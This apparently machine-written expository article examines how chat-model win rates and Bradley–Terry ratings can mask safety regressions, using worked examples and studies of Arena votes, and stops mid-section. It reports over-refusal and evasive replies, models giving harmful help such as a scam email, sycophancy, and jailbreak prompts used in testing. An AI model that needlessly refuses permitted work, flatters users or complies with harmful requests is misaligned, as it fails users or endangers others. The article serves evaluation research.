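# Why a single preference win rate can hide safety regressions and over-refusal in chat models

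## How chat models are compared, and the failures a comparison should catch

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation. Most conversational questions have no single correct answer, so developers often evaluate a chat model by having it and another model answer the same prompt and asking a judge to pick the better answer. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win. Companies use win rates to choose between versions of a model, and public leaderboards use the same kind of comparison to rank released models.

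A win rate can rise while the model becomes less safe. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chat assistant, people voted on the results, and the agents then had three more days to improve their models. Over those days, the model trained by the agent MiniMax M3.1 Flash went from 92 rating points behind a reference model from NVIDIA to 24 points behind, after adjustment for answer length and formatting. Its expected win rate against the reference therefore rose from about 37% to 47%. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives on 313 harmful prompts, also rose, from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100.

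The two versions were never compared head to head, and the margins of error on their ratings overlap. This agent also did not train on the votes it received, so the votes cannot have caused the change. A model trained by another agent, Muse Spark 1.3, gained 60 points on the reference, compared with 68 for the MiniMax-trained model, while its harmful help fell from 31.4 to 24.3. It would have been impossible to tell from the ratings alone which of these two models had become more dangerous.

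### How a comparison works

The best-known source of votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A user types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the user votes for one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to hold many users to one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. An automatic filter flagged about 3% of user requests as unsafe, so only a small share of the votes could have concerned such requests.

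Developers also pay raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic hired crowdworkers through two online labour platforms to rate its early assistants. The workers mostly applied their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", and their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The researchers did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

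A language model can take the place of the human judge. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of judge in *LLAMA 2*, their report on a family of models from Meta. Three people rated each pair of answers on about 4,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the judge in separate comparisons. The researchers randomly swapped the order in which GPT-4 received the two answers, because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

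A win rate depends on how ties are counted. In the human ratings, the largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5%, and lost the remaining 32.5%. Its win rate is 36% if only outright wins count, 51.75% if each tie counts as half a win, and 52.6% if ties are dropped. A reader who does not know which rule was used cannot tell from the win rate alone whether the model is ahead.

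Huang and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie. These votes made up 129 of the 1,291 accepted votes in their first round. A tie between two good answers therefore affects the rating in the same way as a vote that both answers are unacceptable.

### From a win rate to a rating

A win rate against one fixed opponent depends on who the opponent is. A model that answers everything may look strong beside an opponent that refuses too often, and weaker beside one that refuses only when it should. Leaderboards avoid the dependence on a single opponent by fitting a rating to results among many models. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model one rating, R, and assumes that the chance of judges preferring model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

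$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The fitting procedure estimates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The 400 only sets the scale, which comes from chess. With equal ratings, the formula gives 50%. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, and A should win about 64% of the votes.

The formula also predicts results between models that were never compared directly. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 3 to 2 and 7 to 3, which multiply to 3.5 to 1, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) uses this example to show how much the formula assumes, since real preferences need not follow the pattern. A might beat B on coding questions but lose to C because it refuses too much, and a single rating per model cannot represent that.

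Chiang and colleagues moved their leaderboard from Elo, the chess rating system, to Bradley–Terry because the latter gives better statistical estimates. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it shows a model's rating, and it reweights the votes so that its choice of pairings does not bias the result (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*). LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open code that computes the ratings, can also adjust for differences in style. These measures make the rating a more reliable summary of which answers people prefer, but they do not measure harm or refusal separately.

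### Why developers report win rates

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In its common form, the developer collects these comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the rejected one. Touvron and colleagues do this by minimising −log σ(r<sub>preferred</sub> − r<sub>rejected</sub>), where r is an answer's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry idea again, applied to single answers instead of whole models. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons.

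The win rate is the natural measure of this training. Bai and colleagues treat reward scores, ratings and win rates as interchangeable in principle. One extra point of reward corresponds to about 174 rating points, or a win rate of about 73%. In practice, when training pushed reward very high, the crowdworkers' ratings no longer matched the reward model's predictions.

Zhang and Ranganath give a formal basis for comparing models by win rate. They set two requirements for any measure built on preference data. When there is one prompt and one answer from each side, the measure must rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's answer. It must also weight each prompt, answer and opponent by how often it occurs. They prove that only the win rate meets both requirements, apart from variants that first rescale the preference probabilities without changing their order.

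The proof applies to measures that use only preference data. If judges miss a harm, or are answering a different question when they vote, the data won't record that harm and the win rate can't reflect it. Weighting prompts by frequency is sensible for measuring general appeal, but it means that a rare kind of prompt has very little effect on the total.

### Four failures

Harmful compliance means giving real help with a harmful prompt, which is a request the model should not fulfil as asked. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, an early version of their chat model responded to a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars by writing a complete plea from a stranded robbery victim, with blanks for the names, while the later version declined.

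Over-refusal is the reverse error, in which the model declines a request it should have answered. It tends to happen on borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. One of Meta's test prompts, for example, asks for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Meta did not count refusals based on a real inability, such as being unable to join a video call. Even in the version trained on the most safety data, over-refusal occurred on only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it was far more common on a set of 210 borderline prompts. A comparison that used only the ordinary prompts would include almost no cases of it.

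An evasive answer neither refuses a request nor fulfills it. Early in Anthropic's project, many of the models Bai and colleagues trained recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Such a reply is polite and roughly on topic, and a test that counts only explicit refusals may miss it.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. For example, a model might call a user's business plan brilliant despite an obvious flaw. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 over this kind of behaviour. Preference votes are poorly suited to catching sycophancy because the voter is often the person being flattered.

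The easiest way to reduce harmful compliance is to make a model refuse more, but the model will then usually refuse some harmless requests too. Loosening the model tends to reduce over-refusal but increase harmful compliance. A change in one overall number cannot show whether the model has become stricter, looser or neither. Four of the models in the first round of RSI Arena illustrate this. FORTRESS, a second safety test, scores risk on 500 adversarial prompts and also includes 500 harmless ones.

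| Agent that trained the model | Human rating | Harmful help (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | Risk (FORTRESS, lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 982 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 43.6 | 53.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 0.0 | 17.9 |

The Kimi- and Gemini-trained models are one rating point apart but at opposite ends of the StrongREJECT scale. The Step-trained model looks like the safest of the ten on both tests, but it refused 22.8% of the harmless FORTRESS prompts, against 2.4% for the NVIDIA reference. Voters rated it level with the Muse-trained model, which gave a lot of harmful help. Huang and colleagues link both models' low ratings to short or cut-off answers, so the votes may have had little to do with either harmful help or over-refusal.

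A low harm score alone can also be misleading. The untrained base model had a lower FORTRESS risk than any of the ten because it seldom produced a coherent answer.

### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Developers encountered this conflict early. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the researchers then treated as the losing one.

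Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Scoring below chance means that a model had learned a consistent preference that was wrong for the new setting. For example, the eager, detailed answer that wins on an ordinary request should often lose when the user asks for help with a bank robbery. Reward models trained on a mixture of both sets handled both kinds of prompt, and larger ones did so more reliably. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, notes that chat models trained on both sets had been significantly more harmless than those trained on helpfulness alone.

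The mixture did not eliminate evasive answers, which Bai and colleagues attributed to how they had collected the data. Workers had picked the worse answer at every turn, so the data held few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A flat "I can't answer that" also probably scores very well on a hostile prompt, and it is easier to learn than being useful. The team partly corrected the balance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and recommended that others ask workers for the best answer rather than the worse one.

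Meta went further and trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Touvron and colleagues cite the trade-off that Anthropic had found, and note that detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful but are plainly unsafe. Separating the tasks also let Meta give raters different instructions for each. The two reward models learned different things. On pairs of helpfulness answers where raters had called one significantly better, the helpfulness model picked the preferred answer 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On the equivalent safety pairs, the safety model picked it 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

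Two scores still did not catch every regression. The third version of the chat model trained this way was better overall than the earlier versions but worse at writing poems that rhyme, which the team noticed by reading its output.

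## How an average over prompts hides a change on a few of them

A chat model can improve overall and still get worse at one kind of task, as Llama 2 did with rhyming poems, because most prompts in a test set ask for something else. The way evaluators calculate a win rate affects how clearly the decline shows. In a standard definition, given in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), the win rate is the average chance that people prefer the model's answer when a prompt is picked at random from the set, with every prompt equally likely. In practice, an evaluator averages the results over all the prompts.

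An evaluator can reach the same average in two steps. The first is to divide the prompts into slices, which are groups that share a property such as topic or risk, and find the win rate in each. The second is to average the slices in proportion to their size:

$$W = \sum_k p_k \, w_k$$

Here W is the headline win rate over the whole prompt set, p<sub>k</sub> is the share of prompts in slice k, and w<sub>k</sub> is the win rate on that slice. The shares add up to 1.

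Suppose a developer compares a new model with the one it would replace on 1,000 prompts, of which 960 are ordinary, 20 are harmful and 20 are borderline. Voters prefer the new model on 55% of the ordinary prompts, but on only 10% of the harmful ones and 10% of the borderline ones:

$$W = 0.96 \times 0.55 + 0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.532$$

The new model comes out ahead, with a W of 53.2%. If it had stayed level with the old model on the other 40 prompts, W would have been 54.8%, so a collapse on both small slices lowers W by 1.6 points. Even if the new model lost all 40, it would draw overall by winning 52.1% of the ordinary prompts.

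### Rare prompts carry little weight

A slice with 2% of the prompts can't move W by more than 2 points, even if the win rate there drops from 100% to zero. A fall from 50% to 10% on the harmful slice means eight fewer wins, which lowers W by 0.8 points. Eight extra wins among the 960 ordinary prompts would cancel it.

The weights also affect what developers work on. In this example, a one-point gain on ordinary prompts raises W 48 times as much as a one-point gain on harmful ones. A team that tunes its model to raise W therefore has little reason to spend time on harmful prompts.

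Tuning a model to a particular mix of prompts can raise its win rate a lot without a matching gain elsewhere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, describes three small models that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. On a set of difficult Arena prompts, the model with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, while the model with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The experiment did not measure safety.

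A topic's weight in the average depends on how many prompts people wrote about it. One published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer, though nobody had decided that *Star Trek* mattered more. Similarly, if 2% of the prompts in a set are harmful, that share reflects how people assembled the set, not how much harm matters.

### Voters may prefer the harmful answer

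In the example so far, voters marked the new model down for its behaviour on harmful prompts. Voters who judge answers by usefulness may do the opposite. Suppose the new model starts complying with harmful requests and voters prefer its answers on 90% of them, while it still wins only 10% of the borderline prompts. W then rises from 53.2% to 54.8%.

A model that tied with the old one on both small slices would have the same W. The developer therefore could not tell from W whether the new model had kept its old behaviour on these prompts or now helped with harmful requests and did badly on borderline ones.

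Adding more harmful prompts would make this worse. If the developer replaced 180 of the ordinary prompts with harmful ones, and voters kept voting the same way, W would rise to 61.1%. A larger share of harmful prompts helps only if the judges count harm against an answer, which depends on who they are and what the evaluator has asked them to judge.

### Two unsafe answers can draw

A comparison shows which answer a voter preferred, but not whether either was acceptable. If both models refuse all 20 harmful prompts and voters call every pair a tie, the slice has a win rate of 50% and adds one point to W. The result is the same if both models give dangerous instructions every time, voters choose "both are bad", and the evaluator counts those votes as ties, as Huang and colleagues do. If the new model's dangerous instructions are clearer, voters may prefer them, which would raise its win rate.

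Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe voters who each have a threshold for an acceptable answer. A voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. The pick depends only on which answer is better, so two models can get worse together without any change in how often one beats the other.

Their study of Arena shows that one of these judgements can change while the other does not. They analysed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for a given pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 it rose by 1.91 points a month, yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Since the models were fixed, and changes in prompts or in the website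 did not explain the rise, Chen and colleagues conclude that voters had become harder to please. The stronger model's share did not reveal this, and it probably would not reveal a decline that affected both models equally, although the study did not test that.

Counting the "both are bad" votes separately would recover some of the lost information, but it would be a poor way to detect safety regressions. A voter may vote this way because both answers were wrong, both were refusals or both were dangerous. Voters also became stricter over time, rejecting answers in 2024 that voters in 2023 had accepted. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by using other pairs of unchanged models, judged in the same month, as a reference, which cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

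### A vote does not record severity

Each prompt in the example counts for 0.1 points of W, so a win for a slightly better-worded email offsets a loss for giving a working recipe for a poison.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with three prompts. On one, model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice. On the other two, model B has better spelling and style, so B wins two prompts out of three. If people value the medical correction at 100 and each of B's improvements at 0.2, A is far better overall, but the votes don't record these values.

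They prove that no training method based only on which answer won can always find the model its developer would most prefer. The proof constructs a case in which the votes do not determine which model is best. It does not show how often training on votes goes wrong in practice.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that votes can fail to show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Almost everyone prefers correct spelling to a mistake and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements would win close to 100% of votes. The Bradley–Terry model would treat them as equally large, because it assumes that people agree more often when the difference is large. Most preference datasets also have only one vote for each pair of answers, which is too few to measure agreement.

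Their alternative is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected prices for more than 25,000 pairs, and raters reported that each judgement took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary vote. A model trained on the prices predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the votes alone. Some advantage was likely, since only one model was trained on prices, but the result shows that the prices were more than noise and contained information the votes did not. Prices would not help with raters who want the harmful answer, because they might offer more for it.

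In the worked example, even a rough idea of severity can change which model is better. With no ties, the new model wins 528 ordinary prompts and loses 432, a net gain of 96. On the other 40 prompts, which are harmful or borderline, it wins 4 and loses 36, a net loss of 32. The headline win rate counts every prompt equally, so the new model comes out ahead. But if a harmful or borderline prompt matters more than three times as much as an ordinary one, the old model is the better choice.

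### The change is smaller than the sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the prompts that people might send. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty this causes. For n independent prompts with no ties, the standard error of a win rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of W. With W at 53.2% and 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from 50.1% to 56.3%, or about 3 points either side. The harmful slice's fall from 50% to 10% moved W by 0.8 points, roughly a quarter of that margin. The developer would need about 15,000 prompts to bring the margin down to 0.8 points.

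The same fall, hidden in the average over all 1,000 prompts, is easy to see in the slice of 20. If voters had no real preference between the two models, the new one would win two or fewer of those 20 prompts only about once in 5,000 tests.

Smaller declines are harder to detect. Seven or fewer wins out of 20 would happen by luck about 13% of the time, so an observed win rate of 35% is weak evidence of a real change. Twenty prompts are enough to detect a collapse, but to rule out a moderate decline, the developer needs a larger slice and a margin set in advance.

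These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Miller shows that in DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one from the simple formula. By the same reasoning, 20 harmful prompts made by wording each of five requests in four ways might carry little more information than five prompts.

Evaluators can regain some precision when they score two versions of a model separately on the same prompts, for example in a safety test. Miller recommends subtracting one version's score from the other's on each prompt instead of comparing the two averages. Prompts that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting removes that shared variation. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

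### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose the developer ignores the votes, reads the answers to the 20 harmful prompts, and finds that none gives harmful help. If the model's true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of 20 safe answers is (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>, which is still 5% when p is 13.9%. A clean result on 20 prompts is therefore compatible with a model that fails on nearly one such prompt in seven.

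The rule of three is a shortcut for larger samples. If n trials produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. If 300 prompts produce no failures, the limit is about 1%.

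Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests to calculate how far a clean result should shift the odds between a harm occurring at a given rate and at half that rate. On AdvBench, a test set of 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds almost fourteenfold towards the lower rate if the higher rate is 1 in 100, but only about 1.3-fold if it is 1 in 1,000. If the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not double the odds.

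A clean test is therefore good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test, graded in the same way. Kaur notes that a more discriminating method can provide far more evidence per trial. If an attack succeeded 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failed attack would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do when the failure rate in question is 1 in 1,000.

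### Ratings can reverse when the prompts differ

A headline win rate on a fixed prompt set is an average over its prompts, so it must lie between the lowest and highest slice win rates. A model that loses every slice therefore cannot have a W above 50%. For example, if the new model won 49% of the ordinary prompts and 10% of the prompts in each other slice, W would be 47.4%.

This protection disappears when the models are tested on different prompts. Suppose the old and new models are each compared with the same reference model 1,000 times, but at different times. The old model gets an even mix of ordinary prompts and harmful or borderline ones, while the new model gets mostly ordinary ones.

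| Model | Wins on ordinary prompts | Wins on harmful or borderline prompts | Ordinary / other prompts faced | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 30% | 500 / 500 | 45.0% |
| New | 58% | 20% | 960 / 40 | 56.5% |

The new model is worse on both kinds of prompt, yet its overall win rate is 11.5 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap equals a lead of about 80 rating points. On the new model's mix of prompts, the old model would have had a win rate of 58.8% and stayed ahead. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

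The prompts on Arena change over time. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Arena also retires models, and their old results stay in the data.

A simulation in the same paper shows how these two facts can combine. Four models competed mostly on one kind of task at first, then increasingly on another. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind but only a 20% chance on the second. When D left halfway through, the final ranking was completely different from the one with all four present throughout, with B and C too high and A and D too low.

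The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows what can happen, not how far off Arena's real ratings are. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, for pairs of unchanged models, the stronger one's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat through 2024. This suggests that the changing prompts did not, on average, shift the results between the same two models. The ratings could still be unfair to models that were never compared on the same prompts.

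### Raters with different aims

The win rate for each slice is also an average over raters, who may be judging different things. Anthropic's early data combined choices of the more helpful answer with choices of the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both is given the prompt, the answers and the choice, but not whether the rater was asked about helpfulness or harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input.

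They prove that standard preference training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a well-known voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers. The Borda count of an answer a is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer b from the set of possible answers A:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

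This is effectively the answer's win rate against all the alternatives, so training on pooled votes favours answers that win often, no matter how much is at stake for the raters who disagree.

In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and lose 1 unit of benefit each because the information is a small nuisance to them. The other 20% gain 10 units each. Including the information brings an average benefit of 1.2 units per user but wins only 20% of the votes, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

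More votes would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit. The Borda count ranks answers correctly when disagreement is random and takes the same form for every answer, but that condition fails if some raters consistently reward compliance with harmful requests and others consistently punish it.

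*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) draws a related distinction between one person's repeated votes and votes pooled from different people. If one person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, many repeated votes on each pair would reveal how strongly they felt, because they would choose less consistently when their preference was weaker. Pooled votes may not reveal this, because a 60% win rate could mean that everyone mildly prefers the winner, or that 60% of people strongly prefer it and 40% strongly prefer the alternative.

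The same thing can happen on the harmful slice of the worked example. Suppose raters who judge usefulness prefer the more compliant new model 90% of the time, and raters who judge harm prefer it 10% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the slice win rate is 50%, as if nothing had changed. With the same models and answers, the win rate is 66% if 70% of the raters judge usefulness, and 34% if 30% do.

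Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for this effect in reward models trained on Anthropic's data. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into a harmful answer, and had each reward model choose between a safe and a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness data preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both, a mixture that Bai and colleagues had found to work on both kinds of prompt, still preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time.

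The team then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range may mean that raters judged by different standards. When the team used the bottom of the range to rank answers, the better of two versions ranked the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of cases. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary mixed model. The team tested only how the reward models chose between existing replies and did not train a chat model on the new scores.

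Giving less weight to strong minority views is not always a mistake, since, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But their results show that counting votes implicitly decides whose preferences matter, in a way the developer may not have intended.

### What the case for win rates assumes

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a win rate is the only measure that preference data alone can support. Their proof is compatible with the Borda count result, because a Borda count is itself a kind of win rate. A win rate can be the measure that fits the votes even though the votes may not contain what a developer wants to know.

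For each prompt and pair of answers, Zhang and Ranganath's proof assumes a single probability that raters prefer one answer to the other. This probability depends on where and how the evaluator collects the votes. The proof does not require raters to notice harm or share one aim, so under its assumptions, 34%, 50% and 66% in the example above would all be valid results for the harmful slice, each for a different group of raters.

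The proof allows rescaling, for instance to give near-unanimous choices extra credit, but rescaling cannot show how serious each error was. If a spelling correction and a medical correction both win 99% of votes, any rescaling will give them the same score.

Zhang and Ranganath require each kind of prompt to count in proportion to how common it is, which amounts to assuming a weighted average over prompts. Judging a model by the kind of prompt it handles worst would break this requirement, although a developer might have good reasons to do so.

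But the proof doesn't limit which prompts the evaluator chooses. A developer can report a separate win rate for harmful prompts or give the slices equal weight. If the three slices in the worked example were the same size and their win rates stayed at 55%, 10% and 10%, W would be 25% instead of 53.2%. Both figures meet Zhang and Ranganath's requirements, and the proof gives no reason to prefer either.

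## How people vote on refusals and on flattery

A safety regression can raise or lower a win rate, depending on how voters judge the answers it affects. Refusals and flattery are the most closely studied cases. Arena voters usually penalise refusals, even when the request looks harmful, and people tend to rate a chatbot that takes their side above one that criticises them.

### How refusals fare on Arena

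*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons. Each had one prompt and two answers, so no later message could have affected the vote.

Pasch sorted the answers into five types. An ethical refusal declines a request because it seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate. A technical refusal declines because the model lacks an ability or some information, such as today's gold price. Ethical and technical disclaimers mention the same kinds of concern but attempt the task anyway, and all other answers count as normal. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the whole set. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled answers held back for testing.

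The last column of the table counts each tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Tied | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.16% | 36% | 31% | 33% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.24% | 38% | 28% | 34% | 52.0% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.74% | 30% | 31% | 39% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 39% | 46% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 41% | 51% | 28.5% |

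Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, half the rate of technical refusals and less than a quarter of the rate of normal answers. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%.

Some of this gap could arise because weaker models refuse more often and would lose anyway. Pasch therefore ran a regression that controlled for the pair of models, the length of their answers and how closely each answer matched the prompt's content. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points, compared with 21.4 points for a technical refusal.

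An ethical disclaimer lowered the win rate by only 7.3 points. In one of Pasch's examples, a model's response includes a disclaimer that it does not encourage gambling, then gives the betting formulas the user wanted. If the prompt is harmful, giving full help after a warning is still harmful compliance, but a model would probably lose far fewer votes for it than for refusing.

### Flagged prompts and the wording of refusals

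Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request was plainly sensitive. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals won 11% and lost 43% of comparisons on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged prompts.

The results varied by category. Refusals of requests flagged as illicit won 15% of the time, lost 34% and tied 51%, and both models may have refused in many of the ties. Refusals of requests flagged as violent won 5% of the time and lost 57%, no better than refusals of unflagged prompts. The filter's categories for violent and sexual content also cover legal material, so some voters may have found these refusals excessive.

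Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or more similar to the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in similarity went with a 1.6-point gain. Pasch concludes that developers should avoid stock phrases and give reasons or alternatives. These findings are correlations, and models may write longer refusals for milder requests. Even with a 9-point gain, the average ethical refusal would win about 17% of the time, less than half as often as normal answers.

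### What a model would gain by never refusing

Pasch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much refusing costs a model on Arena. Replacing an ethical refusal with a normal answer raises the chance of a win by 37.5 points and, in the fuller version of the regression, lowers the chance of a tie by 5.5 points. With ties counted as half a win, that is worth 34.75 points per refusal. A model that refused 2.66% of prompts on ethical grounds, the average in this data, would therefore gain

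$$\Delta W \approx 0.0266 \times (0.375 - 0.5 \times 0.055) \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9 points of headline win rate. Using the plain difference between the win rates in the table, 51.5% and 28.5%, gives 0.6 points instead. For a model that starts level with its rivals, this range corresponds to roughly 4 to 6 rating points under the Bradley–Terry formula. A stricter model would have more to gain. If it refused 10% of prompts, the regression figure implies a rise of about 3.5 points, or 24 rating points.

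Based on the plain differences, ending refusals on prompts that the moderation filter did not flag would add about 0.47 points, and ending them on flagged prompts would add another 0.14. A developer could therefore get roughly three-quarters of the gain without answering any flagged prompts, but answering those too would raise the headline win rate further.

The estimate is rough because prompts that draw refusals differ from other prompts. The people who send them may vote differently, and the opposing model is more likely to refuse as well, in which case a model that answers might win far more often than usual. The regression also holds length constant, but a real answer would usually be longer than the refusal it replaced, and longer answers tend to win. Both effects would make the true gain larger than the estimate. But some voters would vote against an answer to a request they thought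 the model should decline.

The models in Pasch's 2025 paper are also old, and newer ones may refuse less often, refuse different prompts or explain their refusals better. However heavily voters penalize refusals, refusing 2.66% of prompts can lower a model's win rate by at most 2.66 percentage points.

### Other votes and other raters

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find recurring differences between paired answers, then measured how each difference affected the vote. They did not choose the features in advance, and they excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Refusing had the strongest effect of any feature in the LMArena data, lowering the win rate by 31 points with length held constant. This is close to the estimate from Pasch's regression.

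*EvalTree* (2025) examines pairs in which a moderation filter flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters chose the flagged answer 50.9% of the time and the other answer 28.0%, and the rest were ties. With ties counted as half a win, the flagged answers had a win rate of 61.4%. This is well below the 90% that the worked example assumes for harmful answers, but it is above 50%, so a model could gain votes on prompts like these by becoming more toxic. However, toxic content is not the same as harmful help. The other answer was also often a refusal, so people may have voted against the refusal rather than for the toxic content.

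Raters in other settings do not all share this preference. Movva and colleagues also applied their method to Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, where answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower than answers that refused. The task probably explains much of the difference between settings, since some of Anthropic's raters were judging harm. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares the traits that different groups of raters reward, found that general Arena votes did not actively favour less harmful answers or ones that raised ethical considerations, while votes in the two other datasets it covers did.

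The penalty for refusing is hard to find in some data. In the comparisons studied in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), refusal barely distinguished the answers raters chose from those they rejected. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines users' replies to answers in two collections of logged chats. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in one and under 1% in the other, and they were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback. Most complaints concerned unsatisfactory answers, not refusals.

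These users saw only one answer at a time, which may explain part of the contrast with Arena, because a refusal looks worse next to a full answer to the same question. The same study found that some people trying to jailbreak the model praised it to encourage further harmful answers. A developer who trained on positive feedback without reading the conversations would reward the model for complying with these attempts.

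### Refusals and competition between models

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect competition. They fitted a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick. It covers both a user's decision to send a risky prompt and their choice between answers when some models may refuse.

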